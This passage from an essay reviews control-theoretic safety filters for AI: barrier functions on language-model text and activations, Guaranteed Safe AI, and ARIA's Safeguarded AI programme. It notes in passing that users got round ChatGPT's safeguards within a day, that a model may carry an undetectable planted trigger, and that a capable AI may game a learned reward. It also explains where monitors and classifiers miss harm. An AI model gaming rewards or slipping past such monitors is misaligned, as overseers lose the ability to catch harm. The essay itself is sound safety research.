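Their example is a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to put a bowl in the microwave, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the child may choose a metal bowl. Asking for a microwave-safe bowl avoids this if the child knows what the phrase means. If the designers allow for a child who doesn't, the chatbot must explain more. If they allow for every physically possible response, no instruction that involves a microwave is safe. The set of plausible responses is the assumption φ, and the designers have to choose it.

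Bajcsy and Fisac prove a safety guarantee for a filter on such a system's outputs. The filter has a cautious fallback policy, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a proposed output, and a rule that replaces any output that fails this check. If the starting state passes the check, the system never enters the failure set, for any human behaviour within the assumed range. Like other safety filters, this one works however the AI chooses its outputs.

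But the proof covers only the failures the AI can detect. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and doesn't detect its effect on the user. They suggest four sources for the failure set: designers' rules, the common sense a model has learned in training, direct feedback from users, and inference from users' behaviour. As anecdotal evidence that models have such common sense, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which an assistant had helped a child make popcorn. GPT-4 identified the risk that the bowl might not have been microwave-safe. This is encouraging for household hazards but little evidence that a model would detect its own subtle deception.

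The monitor also has to predict accurately. In one equation, Bajcsy and Fisac average the safety margin over what the AI might observe next. If there are ten equally likely observations, and nine lead to a margin of +1 and one to −1, the average is 0.8 even though the system fails one time in ten. A guarantee for every case would have to use the worst observation instead of the average. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that learned components will probably limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which still allow rare catastrophes.

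### Barrier functions for text

Several groups have built simpler filters for language models. Retraining a model takes a lot of compute, so these filters act while it generates text. In one family of methods, the state is the text so far, and a separate classifier network scores it. The filter removes any next word that would lower the score too quickly.

Suppose the score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is acceptable, and it must stay above 0.5. Let h be the score minus 0.5, and let the filter allow h to fall by at most half with each word. The text so far is "The new manager is", with a score of 0.9, so h is 0.4 and the next score must be at least 0.7.

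| Next word | Model's probability | Score afterwards | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 30% | 0.95 | 37.5% |
| late | 50% | 0.75 | 62.5% |
| useless | 20% | 0.55 | 0 |

A simple threshold would have allowed "useless", but the barrier condition rejects it because it would take the text most of the way to the limit in one step. After n words, h is at least 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ, which is always positive, so the score never reaches 0.5. The proof is complete as long as at least one permitted word is always available. But a text can reach a point where every natural continuation is bad, just as a drone can fly too fast to stop, and the filter then needs a fallback, such as ending the text.

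Miyaoka and Inoue built a filter of this kind, called CBF-LLM, with Llama 3 as the language model and a smaller network, RoBERTa, as the classifier. They reported that the barrier condition reduced the number of interventions needed to keep the text acceptable.

Other methods act on the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. Carmen Amo Alonso and colleagues use a linear classifier to divide the possible activities into an allowed and a forbidden region, then make the smallest change that moves the current activity into the allowed one. Suppose the activity is just two numbers, (3, 1), the classifier's score is x₁ + 2x₂, and the highest allowed score is 3. The activity scores 5, so the smallest correction is (−0.4, −0.8), which gives (2.6, 0.2) and a score of exactly 3. They tested the method on avoiding toxic language and controlling sentiment, and reported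 that it preserved the quality of the text. The guarantee is that the activity will be in the region the classifier allows.

More recent papers use other tools from control theory. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned barriers to steer language models. It cites both work on barrier functions for groups of robots and alignment research on steering a model's internal activity, a combination missing from the agendas of 2015 and 2016. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) uses a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows without limit as the state nears the boundary, like the stretched coordinates in safe ADP. Control theorists have also taken up the subject. Paulo Tabuada, who wrote the 2019 overview of barrier functions with Ames, co-wrote a paper on barrier functions for text generation for the 2025 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control.

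In the worked examples, the mathematics guarantees that a classifier's score stays within a limit, and that guarantee would hold even if the classifier were useless. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's replies are harmful and the classifier misses 5 per cent of those. About 500 harmful replies per million would get through, each with a valid certificate. If users search for harmful replies that the classifier misses, its average error rate does not predict how many will get through.

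### Guaranteed safe AI

A filter with no model of the reader can guarantee properties of the words it lets through, but not their consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims for guarantees about consequences. Its 17 authors include Russell, Tegmark and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper proposes adding three components to AI systems in critical roles and ranks possible versions of each by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

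| Component | In the drone example | A low level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, which predicts the effects of the AI's outputs | The drone's motion and the limit on the wind | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | None, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification, which defines acceptable effects | Distance above zero | Human judges' intuitions | Everything people might want in every context |
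| Verifier, which checks the AI against the other two | The proof | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

These are Russell's assumption, his requirement and the proof that connects them. A reliable upper limit on the probability of harm would also count as a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A model could also contain a deliberately planted trigger that no practical test would find. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than it supports proof, because bridge engineers also rely on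 inspections and wide safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a mixture of methods, including tests.

They acknowledge that the specification would be hard to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on so many facts about the world that the world model would have to be very detailed. The designer could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

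### Objections and replies

Critics say that modern AI systems are too large and too nonlinear for control theory. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control exist to handle uncertainty, and that even a rough model can yield useful bounds. Work on neural certificates partly supports the critics, since it has produced formal proofs only for physical systems with a handful of state variables. But the text filters avoid this problem by controlling a single score, whatever the size of the language model. Their main obstacle is the uncertain relation between the score and the harm.

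The same worry applies to the model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Engineers can estimate ε for a drone from its flight records, but estimating it for conversations is much harder because people change how they behave as they get used to AI.

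Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need to predict the world well to carry out complicated plans against humanity. This doesn't show that the kind of model they need is possible, since a network may predict people well without containing anything that an auditor could read or a verifier could use. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity, and they propose specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. But as the microwave example shows, the assistant can't say anything useful if that set is large enough.

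The best reply from proponents of formal approaches is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal one at least makes them explicit. Adaptive control engineers defend their theorems the same way. This is a good reason to prefer a proof to an unexplained assurance, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

A further objection concerns specifications learned from people's judgements, such as reward models. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is a serious problem here because a capable AI may find outputs that score well but do harm. More data may not solve it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that most kinds of data about people's preferences, even in unlimited quantities, fit several different reward functions.

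Perrier replies that this problem affects every optimisation method, and that robust control can plan for the worst case. Planning for the worst case works when the error has a known limit. If the classifier's score is never wrong by more than 0.1, the designer can require 0.6 instead of 0.5. Nobody has such a limit for a classifier of harmful text, and people trying to defeat it look for its largest errors.

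Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the requirement for the whole system instead of for each part. An engineer can require that a car never hit a pedestrian without specifying what its vision system must do. This is a strong reply for physical harms. It also works for some of what AI agents do with tools, since "never pay out more than £100 without approval" is a condition on a bank account. It doesn't help with the misled investor, because the harm there is a false belief.

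Systems that rewrite themselves pose a last difficulty. Russell and colleagues note that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, one cannot straightforwardly use a formal system to verify another that is equally powerful. Adaptive control is only a partial precedent, because its proofs cover controllers that change their own settings by a rule fixed in advance.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

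The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that releases only outputs it has verified.

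The programme has since changed course twice. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need, and moved the money to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than expected, so most of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help.

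ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and chose cybersecurity instead. According to the programme's page in mid-2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because the original plan had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and events had proved this wrong. A safer way to deploy AI offers little protection from people who can download a model and run it without a gatekeeper. Nora Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

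ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the behaviour of other developers, and neither change means that the mathematics failed. Still, the programme has moved to an area where requirements are much easier to write. For example, "This program never reads memory outside its own area" is a condition on a state, and a computer can check a proof of it. There is also a precedent in an earlier DARPA programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

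The plan still uses some control theory. Ammann calls neural certificates a promising approach for systems such as a power grid with a neural controller, where writing a proof by hand may be infeasible. Ammann also expects that as proofs become easy to produce, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. Russell's two sources of error therefore become more important, since faster theorem-proving removes neither.

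In early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams on its *Safeguarded AI* page to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each result. The programme ends in 2027. One of Dalrymple's proposed demonstrations was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. Such a proof could help keep an AI agent out of a grid's control network, whatever the agent's goals, but it would not cover the advice the agent gives the grid's operators.
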